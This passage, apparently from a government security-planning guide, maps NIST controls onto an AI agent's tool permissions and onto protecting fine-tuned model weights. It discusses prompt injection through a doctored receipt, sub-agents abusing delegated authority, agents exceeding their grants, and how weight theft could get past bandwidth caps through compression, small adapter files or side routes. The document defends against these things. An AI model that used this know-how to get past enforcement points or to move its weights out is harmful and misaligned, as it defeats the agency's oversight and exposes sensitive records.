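SC-4, which is in the moderate and high baselines, requires the system to prevent unauthorized transfers of information through shared resources, such as when one user releases memory and another receives it with data still in it. But NIST excludes covert channels from SC-4, including those that pass information through timing. Covert channel analysis falls under SC-31, which is in no baseline. A provider could therefore pass an SC-4 assessment even if nobody had looked for a timing channel.

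An assessor tests for leftover data with two accounts. The first fills an accelerator's memory with a known pattern and releases the accelerator. The second then requests the same accelerator and searches its memory for the pattern. The assessor repeats this after normal shutdowns, forced shutdowns and crashes, because software that clears memory at the end of a job may not run if the job ends abnormally. If 300 independent trials find nothing, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under those conditions is below about 1%. If 100 nodes are released each day, a 1% failure rate would still mean an average of one leak a day, so the assessor also needs to examine how the clearing works.

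To test simultaneous use, the tester uses the second account to try to read the neighboring account's memory and to guess from timing when that account is active. A negative result is weaker evidence here, because a better measurement might succeed. Many providers also restrict such tests on hardware that other customers are using, so the agency must then rely on the provider's own assessment.

The agency can avoid much of this by renting whole machines for any node that loads the fine-tuned weights. Whole machines cost more when the nodes are partly idle, but no other customer shares the accelerator while the agency's model is running. The provider still has to clear the memory before it gives the machine to someone else, which happens many times a day when nodes run for 40 minutes.

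## Controlling which tools an agent can use

Limits on compute restrict how many sub-agents can work at once, but one sub-agent with the wrong tools can still do serious harm. The main control on tool access is AC-6 (least privilege). NIST's outline for predictive AI allows for changes in permissions during a system's life but has no rule for making them, so the agency has to write one.

### How an agent finds and calls a tool

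The software around the model keeps a list of tools and gives it to the model along with the task. Each entry has the tool's name, a short description in ordinary language and the format of the inputs. To use a tool, the model outputs the tool's name and values for the inputs, such as a search term or an email address, and the software runs the tool.

Some agents work from a fixed list of tools. Others look for tools while they run, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets services describe their tools to agents. This is convenient, but it can connect the agent to tools run by people its operator may not know. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, about 41% of which offered tools without checking who was calling. The model also chooses tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever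 writes a description can influence the choice. Whoever runs a tool can also change what it does without changing its description. The agency avoids many of these problems by limiting its agent to a fixed list of 12 tools.

### Why permissions fixed per account fail

An ordinary business program runs under an account, and administrators give that account the permissions the program needs. They can work out those permissions because the program makes the same kinds of requests every day.

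An agent chooses its own steps, and two plans for the same goal may need different permissions. In an example from Wei and Xiong, an agent can write a report by processing approved records on local machines or by sending them to an outside analysis service. Permissions limited to what the second plan needs are still excessive, because the first plan would produce the report without sending anything out.

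An administrator who has to allow for every plan tends to give the account every permission that any task could require. The agent then holds all those permissions during every task, even when it reads a document in which an attacker has planted instructions (prompt injection). Wei and Xiong describe a receipt that includes the words "also copy finance-bob". An account with permission to send mail can send it to Bob as well as to the intended manager. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide authority into rights over data, inference, tools and actions, and observe that access control covers only rights over data.

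Tools that are harmless on their own can also be harmful in combination. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads files and a tool that sends data over the network. The agency's operating envelope already blocks a similar combination by requiring the network to stay closed while the database tool is on.

These controls would not block another harmful pair of calls. Suppose one of the 12 tools saves documents to shared folders inside the agency. An employee asks the agent to summarize some sensitive records, all of which the employee may read. The agent queries the database and saves the summary in a folder that 30 people can open. It has permission for both calls, the network stays closed, and the system stays within its envelope. But if only eight people may read one of those records, at least 22 people can now open a summary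 they have no right to see.

Delegating work to sub-agents adds a third difficulty. The easiest way to build a sub-agent is to let it use the main agent's account, but then a sub-agent that only has to tidy a table can query every record, and the log cannot show which agent did so. Separate accounts help, but a sub-agent without the database tool can still ask one that has it to run the query. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program with more authority misuses it on behalf of one with less. Limiting each account also doesn't limit the task as a whole. Wei and Xiong note that two agents allowed one purchase each will make two in total.

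### What six controls require when an agent makes the request

| Control | Requirement | Meaning for the agency's agent | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce approved permissions for information and resources | Block any tool call that no permission covers | Low, moderate, high |
| AC-4, information flow | Enforce rules on where information may go | Keep a summary from people who may not read its sources | Moderate, high |
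| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only the access that assigned tasks require | Set permissions for each task instead of for the account | Moderate, high |
| AC-24, access decisions | Apply access decisions to each request before enforcement | Decide every call on its actual inputs | None |
| AC-25, reference monitor | Enforce policy with a component that is tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze and test | Build the enforcement point to this standard | None |
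| CM-7(5), allowed software | Run only programs on an approved list | Run only approved versions of the tools | Moderate, high |

AC-3 alone would not stop the folder leak, since the agent has permission for each call. AC-4 is the relevant control, but the enforcement point can apply it only with information about what went into the summary. Security labels would be one way to provide that information, if they stayed attached when the agent paraphrased the text.

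A coarser rule avoids that problem. In Wei and Xiong's model, anything an agent derives from several sources inherits all their restrictions, and unlabeled material carries every restriction it may have picked up. The agency can apply this to a whole task without inspecting the text. Let R be the set of records the task has read, A(r) the people who may read record r, and D the people who can open the destination folder. The enforcement point allows the save only if

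D ⊆ ⋂ A(r), over all r in R,

which means that everyone who can open the folder may read every record the task has read. In the example, the right-hand side contains at most eight people, so a folder with 30 readers fails. The enforcement point needs only the database's existing access lists and a note of which records each task has opened.

The rule will block some harmless saves. A task that opens one restricted record by mistake cannot save anything to a widely accessible location afterwards, even text that uses nothing from that record. The rule also fails to catch anything the model repeats from the records it was fine-tuned on, because the task never opened them.

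Under AC-25, the agent's code runner must have no way to alter the enforcement point's rules, and every tool call must go through the enforcement point. The enforcement point must also be small enough to test, so a second language model can't serve as the reference monitor, though it could still flag suspicious calls for a person to review. The agency adds AC-24 and AC-25 to its baseline, and limits AC-25 to its policies on tool calls to keep the enforcement point small.

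For CM-7(5), the agency already relies on a confined environment for its code runner. An approved list still works for tool programs the agency runs itself, but it doesn't limit whom an approved mail program can write to. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses a tighter list that gives an agent screening product reviews only two tools, one to publish a review and one to send it to a person. If the policy service is down, the review waits.

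### Tracing one tool call through a zero trust design

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) separates deciding on a request from carrying out the decision. A policy engine decides whether to allow access, using information such as the requester's identity, the state of its machine and the sensitivity of the resource. A policy administrator issues any credential the requester needs and passes the decision to the policy enforcement point, which opens, monitors and closes the connection. The engine and administrator together make up what NIST calls the policy decision point.

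This arrangement suits an agent whose nodes are often added and removed, because every node can have a simple enforcement point while the rules stay in one place where staff can review them.

Suppose an employee asks the agency's agent to summarize complaints about a supplier and save the result. A sub-agent has read the records and tries to save its summary in the folder with 30 readers.

1. The model outputs a request that names the folder tool, the destination and the text. The agent's software has no password for the folder, so it can only send the request to the enforcement point.
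2. The enforcement point identifies the sub-agent by its temporary account. It adds the task number, the network mode and the list of enabled tools, and sends everything to the policy engine.
3. The policy engine checks that the task may use the folder tool, that this permission has not expired and that the system is inside its operating envelope. The request passes all three checks.
4. The engine compares the folder's readers with the people who may read the records. It finds readers without that right and refuses.
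5. The enforcement point blocks the call, logs the rule that the request broke and returns an error message to the model.
6. The sub-agent tries a folder with six readers, all of whom may read every record. The engine approves, and the policy administrator issues a credential for this one save.
7. The enforcement point confirms that nobody has withdrawn the permission since the decision, then calls the tool itself and logs the result. The model never sees the credential.

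Step 7 is included because permissions can change after a decision is made but before it takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each state of an agent's authority a version number. For example, the system might approve an order under version 41 and queue it, and the agent's spending limit might fall before the order is processed. That change makes the current version 42, so the enforcement point rejects the old approval. Under SP 800-207, access is granted per session, and the check can be made somewhat before the transaction. But an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, so the agency decides whether to allow each call.

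A last-second check leaves a small gap when the service belongs to someone else. A mail provider might accept a message just before the permission changes, and no later check can recall it. According to Shajari, the gap can be closed only if the service cooperates, for example by comparing version numbers when it accepts the request. For its own database, the agency can make the comparison and the change in a single transaction.

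### Passing authority to sub-agents

In the sequence above, the policy engine has to know what the sub-agent may do. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes that a central service issue every agent a signed token listing its permissions. If σᵢ is the set of permissions at step i of a chain of delegation, the service issues the next token only if

σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ.

A sub-agent can never receive more permissions than its parent has. Each token refers to the one before it, so an investigator can trace any action to the person who set the task. The service checks every tool call against a list and every output against a list of permitted types. In one example, an agent that may query benefit records tries to send data to an outside address, and the tool-call check blocks it. The agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the output check blocks.

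Patil also maps 20 SP 800-53 controls to delegation. For example, AC-6 (least privilege) means giving each subtask only the permissions it needs, and IR-4 (incident handling) means cutting off an offending agent and every agent below it. Eighteen of the 20 are in the moderate baseline, so the mapping mainly shows how to apply controls the agency already has. IA-9, under which agents prove their identity to each other, is in no baseline and is worth adding.

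The mapping mislabels PM-25 as the insider-threat control, which is PM-12. PM-25 limits the use of personal information in testing, training and research. The mapping also omits AC-24, AC-25 and CM-7(5), although the central service does much of what AC-24 and AC-25 require. Patil excludes SC-5 (denial-of-service protection) as a matter of network infrastructure, but the agency's entry for that control already covers floods from an agent's own sub-agents.

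To test the design, Patil wrote 150 attack scenarios and 366 scenarios of legitimate work. The full system stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate step. The list of permitted calls caught 130 attacks by itself, and the check on outputs caught the other 20.

The system also has a language classifier that judges whether a subtask still serves the original request. It stopped 20 of the 150 attacks early, but the two lists would have caught those anyway. When Patil reworded malicious requests to sound innocent, the classifier caught only 3 of 23. An agency with limited time should therefore write exact lists of permitted calls before it tries to detect bad intentions.

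The perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks, because Patil designed both the defense and the benchmark, and acknowledges building the attack categories so that each had a check that could catch it. The system also did well in smaller tests, some of which used requests from a live language model. A further analysis found no violation of the six fixed rules in 2.7 million states of the design, but this result applies to the software only if it implements the design correctly. The system's checks would not stop an agent from making a permitted query for a bad purpose if the output was also of a permitted type.

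Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The prototype took about 20 milliseconds a step. Most of that was the classifier, and checking a call against the list took under half a millisecond. At 20 milliseconds each, 500 calls a day would add ten seconds.

### Defining authority by its effects

A permission to "send mail" names a tool. Wei and Xiong would instead grant effects, each consisting of an action, a resource and, where relevant, the recipients and an amount. "Send this summary to Alice" is an effect. Every tool then needs an effect contract, a signed statement of everything that a call with given inputs could cause. If κ(c) is the set of effects in the contract for call c, and C is the set of effects that the task may cause, the enforcement point allows the call only if

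κ(c) ⊆ C.

Under this rule, the agent with the doctored receipt can send the summary to Alice but not to Bob. The block does not depend on the model recognizing the trick or on the enforcement point determining why the agent tried to write to Bob. If the mail tool's contract cannot distinguish between recipients, it has to list mail to anyone, and the call fails.

The guarantee depends on accurate contracts, and Wei and Xiong concede that a false one breaks it without any warning. The agency can write contracts for tools it runs itself, but for an outside service it has to rely on the operator's description and its own tests and observations. The code runner can run any program, so its contract has to include everything its confined environment allows.

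Wei and Xiong also sort effects by how easily someone can reverse them. Reading a record needs no reversal, and staff can restore an edited file from a copy, but nobody can take back a message once the recipient has read it. Wei and Xiong require fresh approval from a person for irreversible effects.

The paper contains proofs and a review of 55 existing systems, none of which covers all five parts of the proposed model. It reports no measurements of the model in operation, so the model's cost and rate of false refusals are still unknown.

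### Authority that grows and shrinks during a task

An agent's needs can change partway through a task. Zhang and Zhang fix a ceiling B when the user grants authority and let the active permissions move beneath it. If Q is the set of permissions that the software proposes at some moment, the agent receives

P = Q ∩ B.

The software may narrow P at any time. Widening it requires evidence, such as a record of passed tests, and only a new grant from the user can raise B.

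An agent's test results and error rates usually come from the same session that would receive more authority. If the agent can produce all the evidence it needs, a compromised agent can work its way up to the ceiling on its authority, so that ceiling is the only firm limit. The authorizing official should therefore accept the risk of the whole ceiling, even if the agent normally uses a tenth of it. To restrict a dangerous effect that the ceiling allows, the agency has to require something the agent cannot produce, such as a person's approval. Withdrawing unused permissions reduces everyday exposure, but the agent could earn them back.

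A grant can also become outdated even if the agent stays below its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch: the model or its instructions, the tools, the sub-agents, the phase of the task, the sources the agent relies on, and the enforcement mechanism. Each grant specifies which changes leave it in force, and any other change suspends it. A change of phase is easy to miss because an agent may use the same software to draft a letter and to send it.

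The paper offers proofs but no experiment, and the proofs assume that the monitor misses nothing relevant. The paper shows that if the software loads a network tool without notifying the monitor, an agent can run a permitted test that sends its output to an outside server, and the monitor will approve it every time. The main theorem also covers only single effects, not flows of information, so the ceiling would not have prevented the folder leak.

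Shajari ties an agent's authority to assurance, meaning justified confidence based on tests and other evidence. A genuine test result can stop applying if someone replaces the model or conditions move outside the tested range. The system then recalculates what the agent may do, up to a ceiling.

Shajari ran six test cases on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The declared ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy initially allowed $10,000. When market conditions left the tested range, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could no longer place live orders. It regained its authority when conditions returned to that range. A more tolerant policy, given the same evidence, set the limit at $5,000 and still allowed live trading. In the other cases, the system refused actions outside the declared ceiling, reduced the agent's authority after a change of model but not after a change to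 the dashboard's colors, and rejected an out-of-date approval before it reached the broker.

These cases show that the program follows its rules. The tests fed each change directly to the system, so they don't show whether monitoring would have noticed it. The agency can still apply the idea when staff retrain the model. Earlier test results no longer apply after retraining, so tasks that depended on those results should lose permissions until someone repeats the tests.

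| Proposal | Evidence | Comparison | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patil | 516 scenarios and smaller attack tests on a prototype | The same system with some checks removed | Results on a benchmark that somebody else built |
| Wei and Xiong | Proofs and a review of 55 systems | Features of existing systems | Cost and reliability in operation |
| Zhang and Zhang | Proofs | Rules of existing policies, without a trial | How often grants go out of date, and where to set the ceiling |
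| Shajari | Six cases on a trading prototype | No rival system | Delegation, real outside services and changes that monitoring misses |

None of this evidence is strong enough to justify buying a particular system. But all four proposals place the decision outside the agent's control and keep the agent's authority below a limit it cannot raise. The agency can adopt both ideas without relying on the proposals' test scores.

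### The agency's entry for AC-6

AC-6 has no parameters, so the agency adds its rules to the security plan as detail on how it implements the control. At any moment, the agent may cause only the effects in

C ∩ U ∩ G,

where C is the permanent ceiling, U is what the employee who set the task could do personally, and G is the grant for that task. The values below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
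|---|---|
| Permanent ceiling | The 12 listed tools, in states inside the operating envelope. No task may change the enforcement point's rules or logs, or start nodes directly. Only the authorizing official can raise the ceiling |
| Grant per task | Staff write a template for each type of task. It names the records the agent may read, the places it may write to and how many times it may cause each effect. A task without a template may only read records that are not sensitive |
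| Sub-agents | Each receives part of its parent's grant and draws on the same counts. Sub-agents may not start others |
| Expiry | A grant ends with its task, or after 8 hours if that comes first. A sub-agent's grant ends with its subtask |
| Suspension | New weights, new agent software or a new version of a tool suspends every grant that depends on it |
| Human approval | Required to send mail outside the agency, to delete or overwrite a record, and to save text where someone can open it who may not read all its sources |
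| Form of approval | The approver is not the employee who set the task, and sees the exact content and recipients. An approval covers one call and lapses after 15 minutes |
| No decision available | The enforcement point blocks the call |

The last row suits this agency, which rated availability low, but it would be a poor choice for a hospital, where a blocked call might delay treatment.

The list of effects that require approval is short because approving every action would take too long. Suppose the agent makes 300 database queries, saves 40 documents and sends 10 messages outside the agency on a typical day. At two minutes each, approving all 350 actions would take nearly 12 hours. Approving only the outside messages would take 20 minutes, and the other two named effects should add only a few more requests.

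Templates take work to write and will be wrong at first. AC-6(7), which is in the moderate baseline, requires staff to review privileges at an interval the agency chooses, in this case 30 days. If reviewers let each template grow to cover every tool, the agency will have returned to permissions per account.

### Signs that the entry is failing

Wei and Xiong propose six measures of an agent's authority, but nobody has yet validated these measures at scale. Most of the signs below are based on them, and staff can find nearly all of the signs in the enforcement point's log.

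| Sign | How staff detect it | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks use little of what they receive | Divide the effects used by the effects granted. A task that uses 3 of 20 scores 15% | The template is too broad |
| An effect occurs outside its grant | Compare the tools' own records with the grants | A path around the enforcement point, or a false effect contract |
| An agent acts after its grant ends | Measure the time from withdrawal to the last effect | The enforcement point is reusing old decisions |
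| One request produces two effects | Look for duplicate messages or payments | The software repeated a call after a timeout |
| Approvals take a few seconds | Record how long each approver had the request open | People are approving without reading |
| The log shows no refusals for weeks | Submit a forbidden request every week as a test | Broad templates, or a check that no longer works |

A low score on a single task is weak evidence that a template grants too much, since the template has to allow for some variety among tasks. An effect that no task has used for 90 days is a better candidate for removal. An effect outside its grant is more serious, and staff should suspend the grants involved after even one, until they find the cause.

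If the same rule keeps blocking an agent on the same type of task, the template is probably too narrow, and employees will soon press for a wider one. Staff should read several of the blocked requests before they agree, because the agent may instead be following planted instructions or deliberately trying to exceed its authorization. In that case, a wider template would allow the actions that the rule had blocked.

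## Protecting model weights as copies and outbound channels multiply

Controls on tools limit what the agency's agent can do, but an intruder who gets into one node could copy the model weights without calling any tool. When the system grows from four nodes to twenty, an intruder has more copies to steal and more connections to send them through.

### What a thief gains

A RAND study (2024) explains why people would steal model weights. Producing weights takes computing power, data and good algorithms, but someone who steals them needs only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture to use them, and the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

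RAND leaves published models out of its study because securing one copy of a file that anyone can download is pointless. The agency's model began as a published one, so its general abilities are worth little to a thief. The fine-tuning is what needs protecting, because it may have left traces of sensitive records in the weights. A thief could query the stolen model about those records millions of times, and the agency couldn't log the queries or suspend the thief's account.

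An attacker can also take something of value through the model's answers, without touching the file.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the file | Access to a copy, and a way to send it out | The whole model | Encryption, fewer copies, a cap on outbound data |
| Distillation (training another model on the answers) | A great many answers | An imitation | Limits on queries per account |
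| Model extraction (calculating weights from the answers) | Carefully chosen queries | Very simple models, or parts of large ones | Limits on queries, and answers in text only |
| Drawing out training records | Queries, and preferably some knowledge of the record | Individual records | Keeping records out of training, and checks on output |

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that imitations of a model are usually much weaker than the original. They also cite earlier researchers who used queries alone to recover the exact weights of a simple classifier and the final layer of a larger model.

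For the agency, the most serious attacks are copying the weight file and extracting records. They need different defenses because the amounts of data differ so much. The full file is a terabyte, while a thousand records of two kilobytes each total two megabytes, which would pass through almost any limit on outbound data.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

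| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, an access log, encryption where possible |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people |
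| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output rate, isolated storage |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND described these security levels as benchmarks, not a standard, and said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. RAND matched its measures to categories in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not to SP 800-53 controls, so staff cannot copy them straight into a security plan.

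The levels are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), renames them weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and adds a second scale for protecting research ideas. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an overlay on SP 800-53, is the document closest to an agency's needs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists. It expresses part of SL5 as tailored controls, each with NIST's text, parameter values and supplemental guidance. This preliminary draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. A later revision is meant to map the rest.

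The agency cannot adopt this overlay in full, because the overlay forbids any connection to an outside network and the agency's agent sends mail. SL3 is a more realistic target, since it covers dishonest employees as well as criminals. The agency can add individual measures from higher levels, starting with the limit on output rate. SL3 does not guarantee protection against a state that targets the agency, and the agency should document that remaining risk for the authorizing official.

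### How to categorize weights trained on sensitive records

The agency already protects its fine-tuned weights as sensitive, but it still has to decide how sensitive they are. Under FIPS 199, it can treat them as an information type of their own and start from the records that went into them. If D is the set of training records and c(r) is the confidentiality rating of record r, then

c(weights) ≥ max over r in D of c(r).

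The agency's highest-rated records are moderate, so the weights rate at least moderate. A higher rating may be justified because a thief who gets the weights gets traces of every training record at once, and harm that is serious for a few people may be severe when it reaches a hundred thousand. But a model usually retains only some of its training text and mixes it with invented material, so the weights are a poor substitute for the database.

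Staff can test how much the model has memorized by giving it the first half of 1,000 training records and counting how many it completes correctly. They then repeat the test with similar records that were not in the training data, to see how many it can guess. If the model completes two in each group, it has probably memorized little. If it completes 300 from the training data and two from the other group, the agency should rate the theft of the weights as severely as the loss of the whole database. A good result is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a thief with the weights can try methods that the testers did not.

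The number of copies should not affect the FIPS 199 rating, which measures the harm from a loss. Stealing one of twenty copies does the same harm as stealing the only one. More copies do make theft more likely, which is a reason to change the controls.

If the test goes badly and the agency raises confidentiality to high, the whole system moves to the high baseline, even if the weights are in their own subsystem. That baseline adds controls such as AU-6(6), which compares logs with physical access records, and SC-7(21), which isolates chosen components behind their own boundary protection. Availability is still low, so staff can drop many of the added controls that serve only availability, as they did with CP-7.

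The high baseline does not include SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, or AU-13, on monitoring for disclosure. These controls deal most directly with stolen weights, and an agency has to add them itself whatever the system's impact rating.

The agency keeps its moderate rating and adds both controls. The plan also requires the agency to raise the rating if a record rated high enters the training data, or if the model completes at least 10 more of the 1,000 training records than of the comparison group. The cost of the high baseline may be a good reason to leave a few hundred especially sensitive records out of the next training run, but it is not a valid reason to avoid the high rating.

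### SC-28 and the growing number of copies

SC-28 requires a system to protect the confidentiality or integrity of stored information that the organization specifies, and SC-28(1) requires encryption. The moderate baseline includes both. NIST's outline for predictive AI names SC-28 only as a candidate, with no text on weights. The agency's entry covers the fine-tuned weights in the permanent store, on the nodes' disks and in one backup.

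Encryption at rest stops helping when a node loads the weights, because the processors need them in usable form. Twenty running nodes may hold twenty unencrypted copies in memory. RAND's SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which hardware protects data while a program is using it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current AI chips fall short of what SL5 needs, and that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. The agency can turn on confidential computing where its chips support it, but should not rely on it alone.

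Controlling the decryption keys better protects weights on nodes that come and go. The agency's key service gives a node the key only after the autoscaler has checked the node's image and registered the node. The node keeps the key only in memory, so when it shuts down after 40 minutes, anyone who later obtains the disk finds only an encrypted file. SC-28(3), which is in no baseline, requires protected storage for keys. Thiergart and colleagues specify a hardware key store that even the host computer cannot read.

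The operating envelope also needs its missing limit on copies. With n nodes running, the agency allows at most

k = n + 2

copies of the weights, one on each node plus the permanent store and the backup. That makes six copies with four nodes and 22 with twenty. RAND found that centralizing copies on a few monitored systems is a prerequisite for many other protections, and lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves get in. A researcher's forgotten test copy is exactly this kind of risk, and the limit gives staff a number to check against.

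Growth also makes theft harder to detect from the volume of outbound data. On a system that never changes, a one-terabyte transfer out of the weight store would be an obvious sign of theft. But if the agency starts 100 nodes in a day, the store legitimately sends out 100 terabytes, and one more transfer is hard to notice. Staff should instead match each transfer to a registered node start, and any transfer without a match should set off an alarm.

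### What SC-7(10) requires

SC-7(10) requires the system to prevent the exfiltration of information and the organization to test for exfiltration at an interval it chooses. NIST's general discussion suggests methods such as disconnecting outside networks when nobody needs them, watching for unusual volumes of traffic, and looking for data hidden inside ordinary files.

NIST's January 2026 outline marks the control as outside the moderate baseline and applies it to the deployment and maintenance of a model. Its added text mostly covers what attackers can learn by using the model. NIST wants protection against the loss of information that would help someone attack the model or compromise the privacy of its training data. Tests can look for places where an attacker might feed in material that makes the model reveal more. NIST sets no interval for these tests, but their frequency may depend on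 how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

This is useful advice about drawing out records. But the outline doesn't cover the size of the weights, the number of copies or the speed of the network, so it gives staff little help against someone who copies the file. "Prevent" is also hard to assess, because no test can show that every route is closed.

An assessor can measure a cap on outbound bandwidth. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal for such a cap, relies on the fact that weights are very large files. If a company's servers can send out only a little more data than its customers need, even an intruder who controls all of them may be unable to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues base their SC-7(10) entry on this idea. Their entry calls for hardware that limits the outbound flow from the isolated area holding the weights, and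 this limit works even if all detection fails. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

Anthropic has published an account of using such a cap. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company introduced more than 100 security controls with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" and more experimental than the rest. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before someone noticed. The work had already forced staff to find out how data was leaving their systems, which improved detection. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to weights, and the permission expires automatically.

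Anthropic gave no figure for the cap and no measurement of how well it works, so its account shows only that a large developer could introduce one and keep operating. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought rate limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A cap works when the weights are much larger than the output users need, and the ratio of weights to output is far higher for an agency that sends ten outside messages a day than for a company that streams video to millions of people.

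### The bandwidth calculation

Suppose the agency limits each node to 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) of outbound traffic. The weights take up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. If an intruder controls n nodes and sends a different part of the file from each, the transfer takes

T = (8 × 10¹²) / (10⁷ × n) = 800,000/n seconds.

The calculation assumes that the network stays open throughout, which the operating envelope allows as long as the database tool is off.

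Longer thefts give defenders more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft each day, and detection ends it. The chance that the thief finishes is then (1 − p)^T, where T is the number of days the theft takes. The last column below uses an invented p of 30%.

| Nodes | Total outbound rate | Time to send 1 TB | Chance that the thief finishes |
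|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4% |
| 4 | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days | 44% |
| 20 | 200 Mbit/s | 11 hours | 85% |

With four nodes, the transfer takes almost 56 hours, so a daily log review will happen at least twice before it ends. With twenty, a thief could start just after one review and finish about 13 hours before the next. A daily review that was adequate at four nodes can therefore come too late at twenty, even if the review interval and the limit on each node stay the same.

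The agency already plans a review every 15 minutes while the network is open, which would mean about 44 reviews in 11 hours. That is much better, provided the reviews also include a count of outbound traffic, because a record of the agent's tool calls would not show a file that an intruder sent directly from a node.

The simplest repair is to cap the total for all nodes together. To keep the transfer above 72 hours, or 259,200 seconds, the cap must be no more than

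B = (8 × 10¹²) / 259,200 ≈ 30.9 million bits per second,

or about 31 Mbit/s. Rounding up to 31 would bring the time slightly below 72 hours, so the agency sets the cap at 30, which gives 74 hours. Four nodes can then use 7.5 Mbit/s each and twenty can use 1.5. The agency chose 72 hours to cover a weekend. A theft that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday is still incomplete at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

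A device at the shared exit, outside the nodes, should enforce the cap, because an intruder who controls a node can switch off any limit the node applies to itself.

Even so, 72 hours helps little without good detection. If the agency has a 30% chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief still finishes 34% of the time. To bring that down to 5%, the agency would need a daily chance of about 63%.

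A limit on daily volume helps more. At 30 Mbit/s around the clock, the system could send 324 gigabytes (GB) a day, far more than an agent with ten outside messages needs. The agency adds an allowance of 5 GB a day, after which the network closes until a person reopens it. Sending a terabyte would then take 200 days. The allowance still permits short bursts, so an employee can send a large attachment without waiting. The hardware cap remains in case the software that counts the traffic fails.

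### Where the calculation fails

A thief may not need the whole one-terabyte model. Engineers often save the result of fine-tuning as a separate, much smaller file that the software adds to the original weights. If the agency's file is 1 GB, a thief can steal it and download the original weights from the developer. One node at 10 Mbit/s sends 1 GB in about 13 minutes. At the total cap of 30 Mbit/s, it takes less than five minutes, and the file fits easily within the daily allowance.

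A cap strict enough to make sending this file out take 72 hours would be about 31 kilobits per second, a thousand times lower. At that rate, a five-megabyte attachment would take more than 20 minutes to send. Thiergart and colleagues' cap assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave. When it isn't, they require alternative controls. For the agency, those are encryption, strict control of the key and a short list of people who can reach the file. Merging the small file into the full weights may not help much, because anyone can compare the result with the published version and keep only the differences.

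For the same reason, a partial theft may be worth more here than usual. Someone who has stolen half of the agency's fine-tuned weights can fill the gaps with published ones, and the resulting model may still reveal some records. Brown and colleagues' assumption that part of a model is far less valuable than all of it may therefore not hold here.

Compression shortens every figure in the table. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion weights to about 1.15 bits per weight, then restored it with some further training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model compressed for ordinary use must still run quickly, but a thief can accept slow and costly work to restore it afterwards. At the same ratio, the agency's trillion weights would shrink from a terabyte to about 144 GB, and the 30 Mbit/s cap would delay the thief by less than 11 hours instead of 74.

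The experiments used small models, so the compression ratio for a model with a trillion weights is uncertain. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, so it would be unwise to assume a lower ratio. At 1.15 bits per weight, the agency would need a cap of about 4.4 Mbit/s to keep the transfer time at 72 hours. With the daily allowance of 5 GB, transferring the compressed 144 GB would still take 29 days. An agency that has only a rate limit should calculate it from the compressed size.

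The cap may also miss a channel, because it applies at the exit the nodes share and a tool can have its own way out. If the mail tool passes attachments to a mail server in another department, they leave through that server's connection. If this route carries 100 Mbit/s, the total rises to 130 Mbit/s and the uncompressed terabyte leaves in 17 hours, although the device at the shared exit still shows 30 Mbit/s. Backups, shared folders and log transfers can bypass the cap in the same way.

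The remedy is to apply the limit to the sum of all routes. If b₀ is the limit at the shared exit, T is now the set of enabled tools, and bₜ is the most that tool t can carry out by another route, the envelope requires

b₀ + Σ bₜ ≤ 30 Mbit/s, over all t in T.

The exit limit therefore depends on the runtime state. When the mail tool is on and has its own 5 Mbit/s, the exit limit drops to 25 Mbit/s. Staff have to enter a value for bₜ before adding a tool to the list, and if they cannot find out how much the tool can carry, it should not run on a node that holds the weights. A leak spread over months, perhaps hidden in ordinary messages, could still stay below every limit.

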